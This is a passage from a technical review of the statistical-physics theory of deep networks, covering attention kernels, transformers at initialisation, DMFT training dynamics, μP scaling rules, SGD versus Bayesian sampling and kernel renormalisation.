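The average over the attention scores has no closed form for softmax. Without softmax, the kernel becomes $K'_{ab}=K_{ab}\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2$, so the layer only multiplies the entries between two sequences by a common factor. Dividing the scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ would give a Gaussian limit even with one head, but the scores of a random network would then shrink to zero and the head would average all tokens equally.

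Hron and colleagues improved their kernels by adding information about which positions are close together. On CIFAR-10, their best kernel, a stack of convolutional layers with attention on top, classified 80.7% of test images correctly, against 80.4% for the best earlier kernel of this type. On film reviews, an attention kernel reached 86.1% accuracy, against 85.0% for linear regression on averaged word vectors. The best trained networks at the time reached 97.4%. These kernels do not depend on the labels, so the attention heads cannot learn what to attend to.

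### A complete transformer before training

A real transformer alternates attention layers with small fully connected networks. Each of these blocks adds its output to its input, and a normalisation step rescales every token's vector before it enters a block. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (Dinan, Yaida and Zhang, 2023) follows the kernel through all these parts, using the methods of Roberts and colleagues' earlier book on random networks.

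Normalisation makes the kernel grow linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Suppose every block is a ReLU network with unit weight scales, and a token's kernel entry starts at 1. With normalisation, each block adds $\tfrac12$, so the entry is 13 after 24 blocks. Without it, each block would multiply the entry by 1.5, and it would reach about 17,000. Careful tuning of the initial variances therefore matters much less than in a plain deep network. Dinan and colleagues leave that tuning out, along with the corrections in $1/N$, which they expected would quadruple the length of the paper.

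Learning rates should change as a transformer gets wider. The change in the output after one training step is proportional to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a sum of squared gradients multiplied by learning rates. For an attention matrix with $N^2$ entries, the squared gradients add up to order $N$, so the learning rate should fall like $1/N$. The AdamW optimiser divides each gradient by its typical size, here about $1/\sqrt N$, so it needs another factor of $1/\sqrt N$ in the learning rate.

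| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Learning rate, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and the matrix that combines heads | $1/N$ | $1/N$ | $N^{-3/2}$ |
| Word embeddings | constant | constant | $N^{-1/2}$ |

Making a transformer four times wider means dividing the AdamW learning rate by 8 for the attention matrices but only by 2 for the word embeddings. These rules assume the scaling in which the NTK stays fixed at large width. For mean-field scaling, Dinan and colleagues give modified rules: the learning rate of the attention matrices falls like $1/N$, where $N$ is the width, and that of the embeddings stays constant. They compare scaling strategies on an image classifier and on a language model that restores missing stretches of text. These experiments test a training recipe, which can work well even if the kernel gives little information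 about what the trained model computes.

### Paths through the heads

*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory of Transformers* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) describes trained attention at finite width. Its theory fixes the queries and keys, which ordinary gradient descent can supply beforehand, and averages over the value matrices, the first layer and the readout. To make this possible, the model also computes every head's scores from the raw input and has no nonlinear units between the attention layers.

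A path $\pi$ is a choice of one head in each layer, for instance head 3 in the first layer and head 1 in the second. Following a path, the network mixes the input tokens with the attention weights of the first head, then with those of the second, and ends with one vector $\xi^\pi(x)$. The output is a linear function of all $H^L$ such vectors, with coefficients that are products of weight matrices. The model is therefore a deep linear network acting on a fixed nonlinear expansion of the input, much like a gated network whose gates do not learn, and one can integrate out its weights layer by layer. The renormalised kernel is

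$$\tilde K(x,x')=\frac1{H^L}\sum_{\pi,\pi'}U_{\pi\pi'}\;\frac{\xi^\pi(x)\cdot\xi^{\pi'}(x')}{d_0},$$

where $d_0$ is the input dimension. The order parameter $U_{\pi\pi'}$ is the average overlap, divided by $N$, between the weights that the trained network applies to path $\pi$ and those it applies to $\pi'$. Deep convolutional networks have a kernel of the same form, with paths through positions instead of heads.

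At infinite width $U$ is the identity, so all paths count equally and different paths never combine. At finite $\alpha$ the labels change $U$, which can give a helpful path more weight and can also combine two paths. Suppose one path delivers a signal plus a disturbance, and another delivers only the disturbance. If $U$ has 1 on the diagonal and $-1$ off it, the kernel depends only on the difference between the two paths, so the disturbance cancels, whereas an infinitely wide network would count it twice.

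Tiberi and colleagues observed both effects in a small artificial task. The network saw a sequence of 30 noisy tokens, produced by a process that switches between two hidden states, and had to decide whether the switching probability was 0.3 or 0.7. It had two layers of two heads, hence four paths, and was trained on 100 sequences. One path, which they designed by hand, classified about 94% of test sequences correctly alone, while each of the other three was at chance. The infinitely wide network did worse than the good path alone because two of the other paths added structured noise. With $N=10$, $U$ suppressed those two and gave the remaining one a negative overlap with the good path, and accuracy rose well above that of the infinitely wide network. The advantage of combining paths grew when the tokens were noisier.

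Tiberi and colleagues' other task, deciding which of two labelled images a third image matches, is closer to what transformers do. They trained a network with two layers of four heads on 528,000 examples built from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, then kept its queries and keys and applied the theory to 600 examples. Finite networks again beat the infinite-width limit, including on FashionMNIST, which was not in the training data, though the two were about equal on MNIST. The predictions agreed with sampled networks even at $N=10$. The derivation does not guarantee this agreement, since it assumes few order parameters compared with the width, and $U$ has 136 independent entries here.

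The structure of $U$ also appeared, qualitatively, in the network trained by gradient descent with all its weights free. Tiberi and colleagues used the theoretical $U$ to score each head by the total size of the entries for paths through it, then removed the lowest-scoring heads. Removing two of the eight heads lowered accuracy on Omniglot from 83.8% to 80.2%, and removing a third lowered it to 71.6%. In a network with sixteen heads, removing four lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 82.4%, which means about a quarter more mistakes, though Tiberi and colleagues call these losses marginal. The scores do identify the less important heads, and the theory used only 600 examples to compute them.

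### How one head learns to copy

A theory that freezes the attention pattern does not explain how a head learns where to attend. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) solves a case in which the pattern is learned. It starts from the induction head, a circuit in language models that completes a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B ... A". The circuit needs two attention layers. In the first, each position copies the identity of the token before it.

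Lavie and colleagues isolate that first step. The input is a sequence of $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $m$, and the correct output at each position is the preceding token, or the last token for the first position. The model is a single attention head with trained embeddings, a trained output matrix and one trained matrix in place of the separate query and key matrices. They integrate out all the weights to get an effective action for the attention matrix $G$. Part of this action measures how well an attention pattern lets the network fit the labels, and part measures how rare the pattern is among random networks. The adaptive kernel theories have the same feedback loop, and here the feature that adapts is the attention pattern.

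Symmetry suggests that only two patterns matter, attending to every position equally and attending to the previous one:

$$G=c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{n}+c_2\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the matrix of ones and $G^*$ has a 1 wherever the column is the position before the row. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the order parameters.

The outcome depends on whether attention uses a softmax. In linear attention, which uses the scores divided by $n$ as weights, reversing the sign of the whole pattern changes nothing if the output matrix also changes sign. With little data, the action has one minimum, at $c_1=c_2=0$, and the network's output does not depend on its input. As $P$ grows, that minimum flattens and splits, and $c_1$ rises continuously from zero, which physicists call a second-order transition. The head now averages over the whole sequence, so its output reflects which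 tokens are common but not their order. Later, $c_2$ gradually becomes dominant.

Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head starts out averaging over the tokens. To move away from the average, it must score the previous token higher than the others. With $n=25$ tokens, the gap in scores has to be 1.8 for the head to put 20% of its attention on that token and 3.2 for 50%. The prior penalises the square of this gap. The action develops two minima, one nearly uniform and one that copies the previous token. When enough data make the second minimum deeper, the most probable attention pattern jumps to copying, which is a first-order transition.

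| Attention | What happens | Growth with $n$ and $m$ | Predicted $P$ for $n=25$, $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uniform attention appears, continuously | $m^2$ | 23 |
| Linear | Copying gradually replaces it | $n^{3/2}m^{1/2}$ | 322 |
| Softmax | Jump from uniform attention to copying | $n\ln^2 n$ | about 300 |

Lavie and colleagues trained such heads with Adam and also sampled them with a noisy form of gradient descent. The measured order parameters followed the theory for both kinds of attention, and the boundaries moved with sequence length and vocabulary size as predicted. The agreement depends partly on selection, because some Adam runs with linear attention ended in inferior minima and the results include only those that reached the best one. With softmax, every run reached it. The linear case also has an unresolved discrepancy, with the first transition at 23 training sequences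 in the calculation but at about 100 in the description of the experiments.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying in softmax attention is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities, because a first-order transition happens without warning. This applies to predictions based on measuring networks below the threshold. Their formula does predict where the threshold lies, at least for this task. Their transition also occurs across fully trained networks as the amount of training data increases, whereas induction heads formed abruptly in language models during a single training run. A connection between the two is plausible, because two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains pass through similar stages during training, first ignoring the context, then using token frequencies, then using pairs of tokens.

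### The distance to a language model

| Theory | Queries and keys | Other simplifications | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hron and colleagues | Random | Infinitely many heads, kernel independent of the labels | Photographs, film reviews |
| Dinan and colleagues | Random | Leading order in width, no feature learning | Training recipes tried on images and text |
| Tiberi and colleagues | Trained beforehand, then frozen | Linear values, scores from the raw input, no skip connections, squared loss | Artificial sequences, image matching |
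| Lavie and colleagues | Trained, as one matrix | One layer, one head, very wide embeddings, strong regularisation, squared loss | Artificial copy task |

These experiments did not test either theory of trained attention on a trained language model. Scaling the theories up would take a way to group paths as well as more computing time, because a small language model with twelve layers of twelve heads has $12^{12}$, or about nine trillion, paths, and $U$ has an entry for every pair of them. Grouping paths by their first-layer head might help, since most of the correlations in the image-matching network were between paths that shared one.

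The copy theory has a different obstacle. Two numbers are enough for copying the previous token because the attention pattern is the same for every sequence. The second layer of an induction head has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the position of that occurrence varies between sequences. For 1,000 sequences of 25 tokens, one such head's attention pattern has 625,000 scores.

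## Kernels that evolve during gradient training

The theories of trained networks so far mostly describe the population of networks that noisy training reaches after a long time. They leave out the order in which a network learns things, and they do not apply directly to training without noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, follow the kernels throughout training. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), comes from the physics of spin glasses. It replaces many interacting units with one typical unit that evolves in an average environment.

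### One hidden layer, followed in time

Take a network with one hidden layer and mean-field scaling, and let a number $\gamma$ set the strength of feature learning:

$$f(x)=\frac1{\gamma N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\varphi\big(h_j(x)\big).$$

All weights start as independent Gaussians of variance 1. Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps, with a learning rate proportional to $N\gamma^2$ so that the speed at which the output starts to change does not depend on $N$ or $\gamma$. Write $\Delta_\mu(t)=y_\mu-f_\mu(t)$ for the error on example $\mu$ at time $t$, and $K_0$ for the input kernel. Each unit then obeys

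$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\gamma\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu\,\varphi(h_{j\mu}),\qquad \frac{dh_{j\nu}}{dt}=\gamma\,a_j\sum_\mu K_0(x_\nu,x_\mu)\,\Delta_\mu\,\varphi'(h_{j\mu}).$$

No other unit appears in these equations. The rest of the network affects unit $j$ only through the errors, and in a very wide network the errors are the same for every random initialisation because they average over so many units. The units are therefore independent draws from a single random process, which differ only in their initial weights. Averages over that process, written $\langle\cdot\rangle$, give the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at time $t$, and the NTK moves the errors:

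$$\Theta_{\mu\nu}(t)=\langle\varphi(h_\mu)\varphi(h_\nu)\rangle+K_0(x_\mu,x_\nu)\,\langle a^2\varphi'(h_\mu)\varphi'(h_\nu)\rangle,\qquad \frac{d\Delta_\mu}{dt}=-\sum_\nu\Theta_{\mu\nu}(t)\,\Delta_\nu .$$

One can solve this by hand for linear units. If the inputs are orthogonal with norm $\sqrt d$ and the label vector has norm 1, the NTK has eigenvalue $2\sqrt{1+\gamma^2f^2}$ along the labels and $1+\sqrt{1+\gamma^2f^2}$ in every other direction, where $f$ is the component of the outputs along the labels. Both eigenvalues start at 2 and grow as the network learns.

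| $\gamma$ | Final strength along the labels | Final strength elsewhere | Time until the error is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 4.16 | 0.97 |

With larger $\gamma$, the kernel grows more and aligns more closely with the labels, which speeds up the remaining learning. At $\gamma=0$ the units do not change during training, so $\Theta$ keeps its initial value and the theory reduces to the fixed NTK of Jacot and colleagues. In this limit one has to subtract the network's initial output, because dividing it by a small $\gamma$ makes it very large. Standard scaling corresponds to $\gamma=1/\sqrt N$, so widening a network under this scaling moves it towards the lazy limit, $\gamma=0$.

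### A path integral over training histories

In a deeper network the units do not separate so easily. The same random matrix carries activations up to the next layer and gradients back down, at every moment of training. A change that training makes to this matrix at time $s$ also continues to act at a later time $t$, in proportion to the overlap between the activations at the two times. One therefore needs a feature kernel and a gradient kernel at pairs of times,

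$$\Phi^{\ell}_{\mu\nu}(t,s)=\frac1N\,\varphi\big(h^\ell_\mu(t)\big)\cdot\varphi\big(h^\ell_\nu(s)\big),\qquad G^{\ell}_{\mu\nu}(t,s)=\frac1N\,g^\ell_\mu(t)\cdot g^\ell_\nu(s),$$

where $g^\ell_\mu=\gamma N\,\partial f_\mu/\partial h^\ell_\mu$ measures how the output responds to each unit.

Gradient flow is deterministic once the initial weights are given, so the path integral expresses the probability of a training history as an average, over initial weights, of a product of delta functions. There is one delta function for each unit, example and time, and it is zero unless the history obeys the equation of motion there. Writing each delta function as a Fourier integral adds an auxiliary variable and puts the initial weights in an exponent, where they appear only linearly, so one can average over them exactly. The result depends on a layer's units only through sums over all of them. These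 sums are the two kernels and a set of response functions, which measure how much a unit's signal at one time changes after a small perturbation at an earlier time.

With these sums as order parameters $q$, the probability becomes $e^{N S(q)}$, and at infinite width it concentrates on the stationary point of $S$. There, each unit of layer $\ell$ follows

$$h^\ell_\mu(t)=u^\ell_\mu(t)+\gamma\int_0^t ds\sum_\nu\big[A^{\ell-1}_{\mu\nu}(t,s)+\Delta_\nu(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}_{\mu\nu}(t,s)\big]\,g^\ell_\nu(s),$$

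$$z^\ell_\mu(t)=r^\ell_\mu(t)+\gamma\int_0^t ds\sum_\nu\big[B^{\ell}_{\mu\nu}(t,s)+\Delta_\nu(s)\,G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\nu}(t,s)\big]\,\varphi\big(h^\ell_\nu(s)\big),$$

with $g^\ell=\varphi'(h^\ell)\,z^\ell$. Here $u^\ell$ and $r^\ell$ are Gaussian random functions of time with covariances $\Phi^{\ell-1}$ and $G^{\ell+1}$, and $A$ and $B$ are the response functions, divided by $\gamma$. The terms with $\Delta$ are what training has written into the weights. $A$ and $B$ appear because the activations and the gradients share a random matrix. The NTK at time $t$ is

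$$\Theta_{\mu\nu}(t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\nu}(t,t)\,\Phi^\ell_{\mu\nu}(t,t),$$

where $\Phi^0$ is the input kernel and $G^{L+1}=1$. If $\gamma$ goes to zero, the integrals vanish, the kernels stop depending on time, and the fixed NTK returns at any depth.

To solve the equations, one guesses the kernels, samples many single-unit histories, recalculates the kernels from the samples, and repeats until the kernels stop changing. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the solution closely matched the loss, kernels and pre-activation distribution of a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. They also tried approximations that need less computation: a fixed NTK, a first-order correction to it, and equations without the response functions. Each failed in some regime where the full equations remained accurate.

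The theory is hard to solve at scale because sampling a unit's history requires a matrix with a row for every example at every time step. This matrix has a million entries for ten images and 100 steps, but a trillion for 1,000 images and 1,000 steps, and inverting or factorising it is harder still. For convolutional networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore tested a consequence of the theory instead, that the loss and kernel curves should not depend on width at fixed $\gamma$. On a CIFAR-10 task, networks with 250 and 500 channels had nearly the same curves.

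### How far finite networks stray

A finite network's kernels fluctuate around the infinite-width solution by about $1/\sqrt N$. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate these fluctuations from the curvature of $S$ at its stationary point. Their result holds for both weak and strong feature learning, whereas the NTK corrections that Roberts and colleagues derived hold only for weak feature learning.

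The lazy case needs only a few lines. Suppose there is one training example, and a particular network has the constant kernel $\lambda+\delta$ instead of $\lambda$. Its error is $y\,e^{-(\lambda+\delta)t}\approx y\,e^{-\lambda t}(1-\delta t)$, so the variance of the error between networks is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\delta)\;y^2\,t^2\,e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

The difference in error rises, peaks at $t=1/\lambda$ and then vanishes, because every network ends up fitting the example. For linear units and $N=256$, $\lambda$ is 2 and $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.125, so the errors differ by at most about 2% of the label.

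Feature learning can reduce the variation in the kernel between finite networks. In the linear example with one training input, $\Theta^2-4\gamma^2f^2$ stays constant during training for each finite network. A network whose kernel starts too large by $\delta$ therefore ends with one too large by $2\delta/\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is here the final kernel strength. At $\gamma=3$ the relative spread of the kernel falls from about 6% to 0.6%, while at $\gamma=0$ it stays at 6%. The spread shrinks because a network whose kernel starts too small takes longer to reduce its error, so its features change more, which largely makes up the difference.

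Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the general equations on 1,000 tanh networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on a single example. The average kernel and the average prediction on a test input followed the infinite-width theory, and the squared deviations shrank like $1/N$. With larger $\gamma$, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and lower, and the final test predictions had a smaller variance. In a linear network of depth 4, however, strong feature learning raised the peak variance of the training error, but the kernels' variance still fell relative to their mean.

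The scatter grows with the number of training examples $P$. A finite network's random kernel has entries of order $1/\sqrt N$ that carry error from the label direction into each of the other $P-1$ directions. Each of these directions adds a variance of order $1/N$, so the total is of order $P/N$, even if the size of the labels is fixed. The leading-order formula therefore fails once $P$ is comparable to $N$. Bordelon and Pehlevan leave open whether one can solve the dynamics in the proportional regime, where the equilibrium theories work.

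Large learning rates are less of a problem. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta\Theta$, so training is unstable if $\Theta$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In real networks, $\Theta$ often rises to this threshold and stays near it, a state known as the edge of stability. In networks of 500 units, random fluctuations decreased in this state, although instability might be expected to amplify them. The infinite-width equations still described the average.

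The corrections were larger on a realistic task. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks of depth 6 on CIFAR-10, with eight networks at each width. Narrow networks did worse, and averaging the outputs of all eight did not close the gap, so variance was not the only cause. The narrow networks also learned more slowly. Their learning rate constant, fitted to the loss curve, was lower by an amount proportional to $1/N$, with further corrections below about 100 channels. After rescaling time by this constant, the averaged loss curves for different widths coincided. Finite width can therefore change the mean prediction at a given moment of training mainly by delaying it, which equilibrium theories do not describe.

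Calculating the scatter in full takes even more computation than calculating the kernels, since it needs a matrix with about $P^4T^4$ entries for $T$ time steps. For networks and data sets of practical size, the theory mostly provides scaling laws.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

One scaling law is used to choose learning rates for large models, where trial and error takes a lot of computation. If the initial weights and learning rates are changed with width so that the training curves do not depend on width, one can find the best learning rates on a small model instead. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the rules for networks of any depth in 2021, under the name maximal update parameterisation (μP).

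The exponents for scaling Adam's learning rate with width follow from counting terms. They also appear in the mean-field rules that Dinan and colleagues gave for transformers. Adam moves each weight by about its learning rate $\eta$ per step. A hidden unit sums $N$ inputs, so coordinated weight changes of size $\eta$ shift its pre-activation by about $\eta N$. To keep that shift the same at every width, $\eta$ has to fall like $1/N$. The data fix the number of inputs to the first layer, so its learning rate doesn't need to change with width. Mean-field scaling also requires the readout weights to start at order $1/N$.

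| Weights | Initial size | Adam learning rate | Going from $N=256$ to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer, word embeddings | constant | constant | change nothing |
| Hidden matrices | $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/N$ | divide the size by 4, the learning rate by 16 |
| Readout | $1/N$ | $1/N$ | divide both by 16 |

Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million weights, used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used about 7% of the computing needed to train the large model.

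The theory supplies only the exponents. The constants that multiply the scaling terms still come from a search on the small model, which works only if that model is already wide enough to behave like a large one. The delayed learning of narrow convolutional networks shows how a small model might not be. Ringel and colleagues point out another gap, which is that the recipes rest on solutions for the very beginning of training yet seem to apply throughout. Counting terms across the width of a layer also does not determine how settings should change with the amount of data or the length of training.

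The right scaling is less settled for depth than for width. In a network with residual connections, the outputs of the $L$ blocks add up, so their scale must shrink as $L$ grows. If the outputs are random and independent, their sum grows like $\sqrt L$, and a factor of $1/\sqrt L$ keeps it steady. If training aligns them, the sum grows like $L$, and the factor should be $1/L$. With $1/\sqrt L$ the signal makes a random walk through the layers, while with $1/L$ it changes smoothly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions even in transformers, and that it is not yet clear which one matters more.

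### Does ordinary training sample from the posterior?

Most equilibrium theories average over the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that weights each network by its prior and its fit to the data. Engineers instead start from one random set of weights, follow noisy gradients computed from small batches of examples (stochastic gradient descent, SGD), then stop training. How well these theories describe ordinary networks depends on whether SGD produces networks that resemble posterior samples.

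Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, study Langevin dynamics in infinitely wide networks and derive a single time-dependent kernel that contains both the NTK and the NNGP kernel. Training has two phases. First the gradient dominates, and the average prediction approaches that of regression with the NTK. Then noise makes the weights wander slowly among values that fit the data, until the networks are distributed according to the Bayesian posterior with the NNGP kernel. The average prediction can move back and forth along the way.

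The wandering takes about $s^2/T$ units of time. With $s^2=1$ and $T=0.001$ that is 1,000 units, whereas the network learns a label pattern with an NTK eigenvalue of 1 in only a few. A run that stops once it fits the training data therefore ends in the first phase. Training would reach the posterior if the noise were uniform and the run continued for long enough.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two populations in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They treated a function as a list of predicted labels on a test set, trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, and counted how often each function appeared. They then used the NNGP to estimate the posterior probability of the same functions. A test set of 100 images with two classes has about $10^{30}$ possible labellings, so finding the same function even twice would be unlikely unless training strongly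 favoured a few.

The functions that gradient training finds are largely those with high posterior probability. The probability that training found a function agreed well with its posterior probability for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on images, film reviews and a radar data set, and for several optimisers. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities.

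The comparison by Mingard and colleagues is the best evidence for the Bayesian picture, but it supports only a coarse version. A million runs can reveal only functions with a probability above about one in a million. The comparison also used the NNGP, whose kernel is fixed, so it does not test whether ordinary training reproduces the finite-width changes that renormalised kernels describe. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and batch size, and they call the posterior only the first-order influence on what SGD finds.

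Experiments with finite networks have been less favourable. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posteriors of such networks and found that the samples predicted worse than networks trained with SGD. Predictions improved when they lowered the temperature, which concentrates the distribution more than Bayes' rule prescribes. It is hard to verify sampling in networks of this size, but if the samples were accurate, SGD was not sampling from that posterior.

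The noise in SGD is a reason to expect a difference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a stable distribution around an optimum, which can be close to the posterior with the right settings. In general, as Huang and Deng explain, the noise is proportional in strength to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and it is strongest in directions where the loss curves steeply. It therefore drives networks out of sharp minima more readily than uniform noise would. The probability also keeps circulating after the loss has settled, which cannot happen in thermal equilibrium.

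A simpler objection applies to networks that fit their data exactly. With squared loss, the gradient from each example is proportional to its error. Once all the errors are zero, every batch gradient is zero and the noise stops, so the slow random motion that leads to the posterior never takes place. Randomly changing the labels during training would keep the noise going, but it also introduces its own bias.

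Equilibrium theory is therefore probably a reasonable first approximation for SGD on tasks where the features hardly need to change, but it may be unreliable when they must change more. Weight decay helps because it gradually removes the influence of the initial weights, which is probably why the adapted NTK of Lauditi and colleagues needed it.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that work of this kind will mature into a science, which they call learning mechanics. Bordelon and Jacot are among the paper's fourteen authors, so the argument comes from people who are building the theory. They start from the fact that the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and that one can record every weight at every step. Training is hard to understand because it is complex, but physics has often overcome complexity by describing averages and taking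 limits. They see progress in solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, rules for choosing settings, such as μP, and behaviour that recurs across different networks.

They focus on the training process and mention the Bayesian theories only in a footnote. Their standard is that the theory should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and greatly reduce the need for tuning. μP partly meets the last criterion, since it shortens the hyperparameter search but does not replace it.

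Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning, where most methods still come from trial and error. They also acknowledge that linearised networks often need far more data than real ones, and that each solvable nonlinear model describes only part of learning, with no framework uniting them. They expect even the mature theory to break down for many small or hand-built networks, which they consider acceptable in exchange for a simple account of large ones.

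The structure of the data may be the hardest part, since no one has yet found a simple description of real data distributions. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) avoids the problem by taking the measured similarities between the training inputs as given. Its solution is specific to one data set, so predicting how the curves would change with more data requires solving the equations again with larger matrices.

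## Renormalisation over the modes of the kernel

In the regression formula for an infinitely wide network, the mean prediction recovers label patterns, or modes, with large kernel eigenvalues and loses those with small ones. A theorist can therefore remove the modes that the network cannot learn and work out how this changes the equations for the rest. The removed modes correspond to the short waves that a physicist removes from a field in a renormalisation group (RG) calculation.

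Two other procedures in this literature are also called renormalisation. Kernel renormalisation integrates out weights, one layer at a time in the linear case, and Roberts and colleagues average over layers to see how correlations change with depth. Both keep all the modes of the output function.

### Earlier links between networks and renormalisation

In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab mapped an RG scheme from physics onto deep networks. The scheme groups the tiny magnets, or spins, of a material into blocks and represents each block by a single spin. Mehta and Schwab showed that stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that learn a probability distribution over their inputs, have the same mathematical form, with hidden units in place of blocks. The mapping describes how a layer compresses data but does not predict how accurate a trained network will be.

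The network–field theory correspondence, which James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner proposed in 2020, treats the output of a random network as a field and finite width as the source of interactions. Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022), in *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence*, used it to define a flow for random networks with one hidden layer. They chose an activation function for which the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs:

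$$K(x,x')=s^2\,e^{-s^2|x-x'|^2/2d}.$$

A larger weight scale $s$ lets the function vary over shorter distances, so $s$ works like a resolution setting, and changing it moves the network along a renormalisation flow. The flow equation predicts that the fourth-order coupling grows like $s^{4-d}$, where $d$ is the number of input variables, so with one input variable, doubling $s$ should multiply the coupling by eight. Erbin and colleagues estimated the coupling from 30 ensembles of 30,000 networks each, with $s$ between 1 and 20, and their estimates matched the prediction. They tested only untrained networks with a single input variable.

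Another group of papers treats Bayesian learning itself as a flow, because gradually removing data turns a population of trained networks back into a random one. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024) wrote in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* that this approach had not yet produced analytical predictions of how well networks generalise. They set out to make such predictions by removing modes.

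### Which modes a network can learn

The kernel matrix changes with every training set, so one needs eigenvalues that belong to the whole distribution of inputs. Its eigenfunctions $\phi_k(x)$ are patterns over all possible inputs, each with an average square of 1, and any function that the kernel can represent is a sum $f(x)=\sum_k f_k\phi_k(x)$. For a fully connected network with many random inputs, the first modes are linear functions, and quadratic and cubic ones follow. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is roughly the matching eigenvalue of the $P\times P$ matrix divided by $P$. The fraction of mode $k$ that the mean prediction recovers is therefore

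$$\frac{\bar f_k}{y_k}=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+T/P},$$

where $y_k$ is the strength of the mode in the target. Statisticians call the temperature $T$ the ridge parameter, and the papers on RG write it as $\kappa$ or $\sigma^2$. The formula holds when $T$ and $P$ are both large, so that the differences between one training set and another average out.

For many real data sets the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_k\propto k^{-(1+a)}$, with an exponent $a$ that depends on the data and the architecture. The network then recovers half of the mode

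$$k_P=\Big(\frac PT\Big)^{1/(1+a)},$$

most of every mode well below it, and almost nothing well above it. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, use this boundary as the end point of their flow. (One sentence in their paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but their formula is the one above.) With $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ and $T=1$, the boundary is at $k_P=100$ for 10,000 examples and at $k_P=1{,}000$ for a million:

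| Mode $k$ | Fraction learned, $P=10{,}000$ | Fraction learned, $P=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

### What the lost modes leave behind

The modes above the boundary still affect the prediction. In a random network, mode $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$, and it keeps that variance if the data are too weak to fix it. At any training input, the unlearned modes together add a random number with variance $c$, the sum of their eigenvalues. This number acts as extra label noise for the learnable modes. Jefferson and colleagues showed that removing the unlearned modes raises the ridge from $T$ to $T+c$.

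The same effect appears in the kernel matrix, which is the sum of a part from the learnable modes and a part from the rest. The second part has diagonal entries of about $c$, and its off-diagonal entries are small because the contributions of many modes nearly cancel between two different inputs. It is therefore close to $c$ times the identity, and the regression formula adds $c$ to $T$. For the erf kernel on random inputs, for example, the nonlinear part amounted to 0.040 times the identity.

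Jefferson and colleagues remove the modes in thin slices, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. To average over training sets, they use the replica method from spin-glass theory, which works with several copies of the system. Removing a slice adds the sum of its eigenvalues to the ridge, and this sum must be much smaller than the current ridge. This flow stops at the first learnable mode. Other theorists had already derived a raised ridge, but without a flow or a sharp line between the modes to absorb and the modes to keep.

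The correction matters when $T$ is small. With $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ and $P=10{,}000$ again, the modes above $k$ add about $1/k$ to the ridge. At $T=1$ the modes above 100 add 0.01, which is negligible. At $T=0.0001$ the correction makes the ridge about 2.6 times as large and moves the boundary from mode 10,000 to about 6,200. At $T=0$ it puts the boundary at $k=P$, one mode per example, whereas under the uncorrected formula the network would learn every mode perfectly.

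This changes the learning curve, the test error as a function of $P$. The error is roughly the sum of $y_k^2$ over the modes the network has not learned. If $y_k^2$ falls off at the same rate as $\lambda_k$, that sum is proportional to $k^{-a}$ at the boundary. The error is then proportional to $P^{-a/(1+a)}$ with a fixed, sizeable ridge and to $P^{-a}$ at $T=0$. For $a=1$, a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 10 with the ridge and by a factor of 100 at $T=0$. Jefferson and colleagues offer this as a heuristic, because the approximation is at the edge of its validity when $T=0$. The exponent agrees with one that Yasaman Bahri and colleagues had derived from more complete equations.

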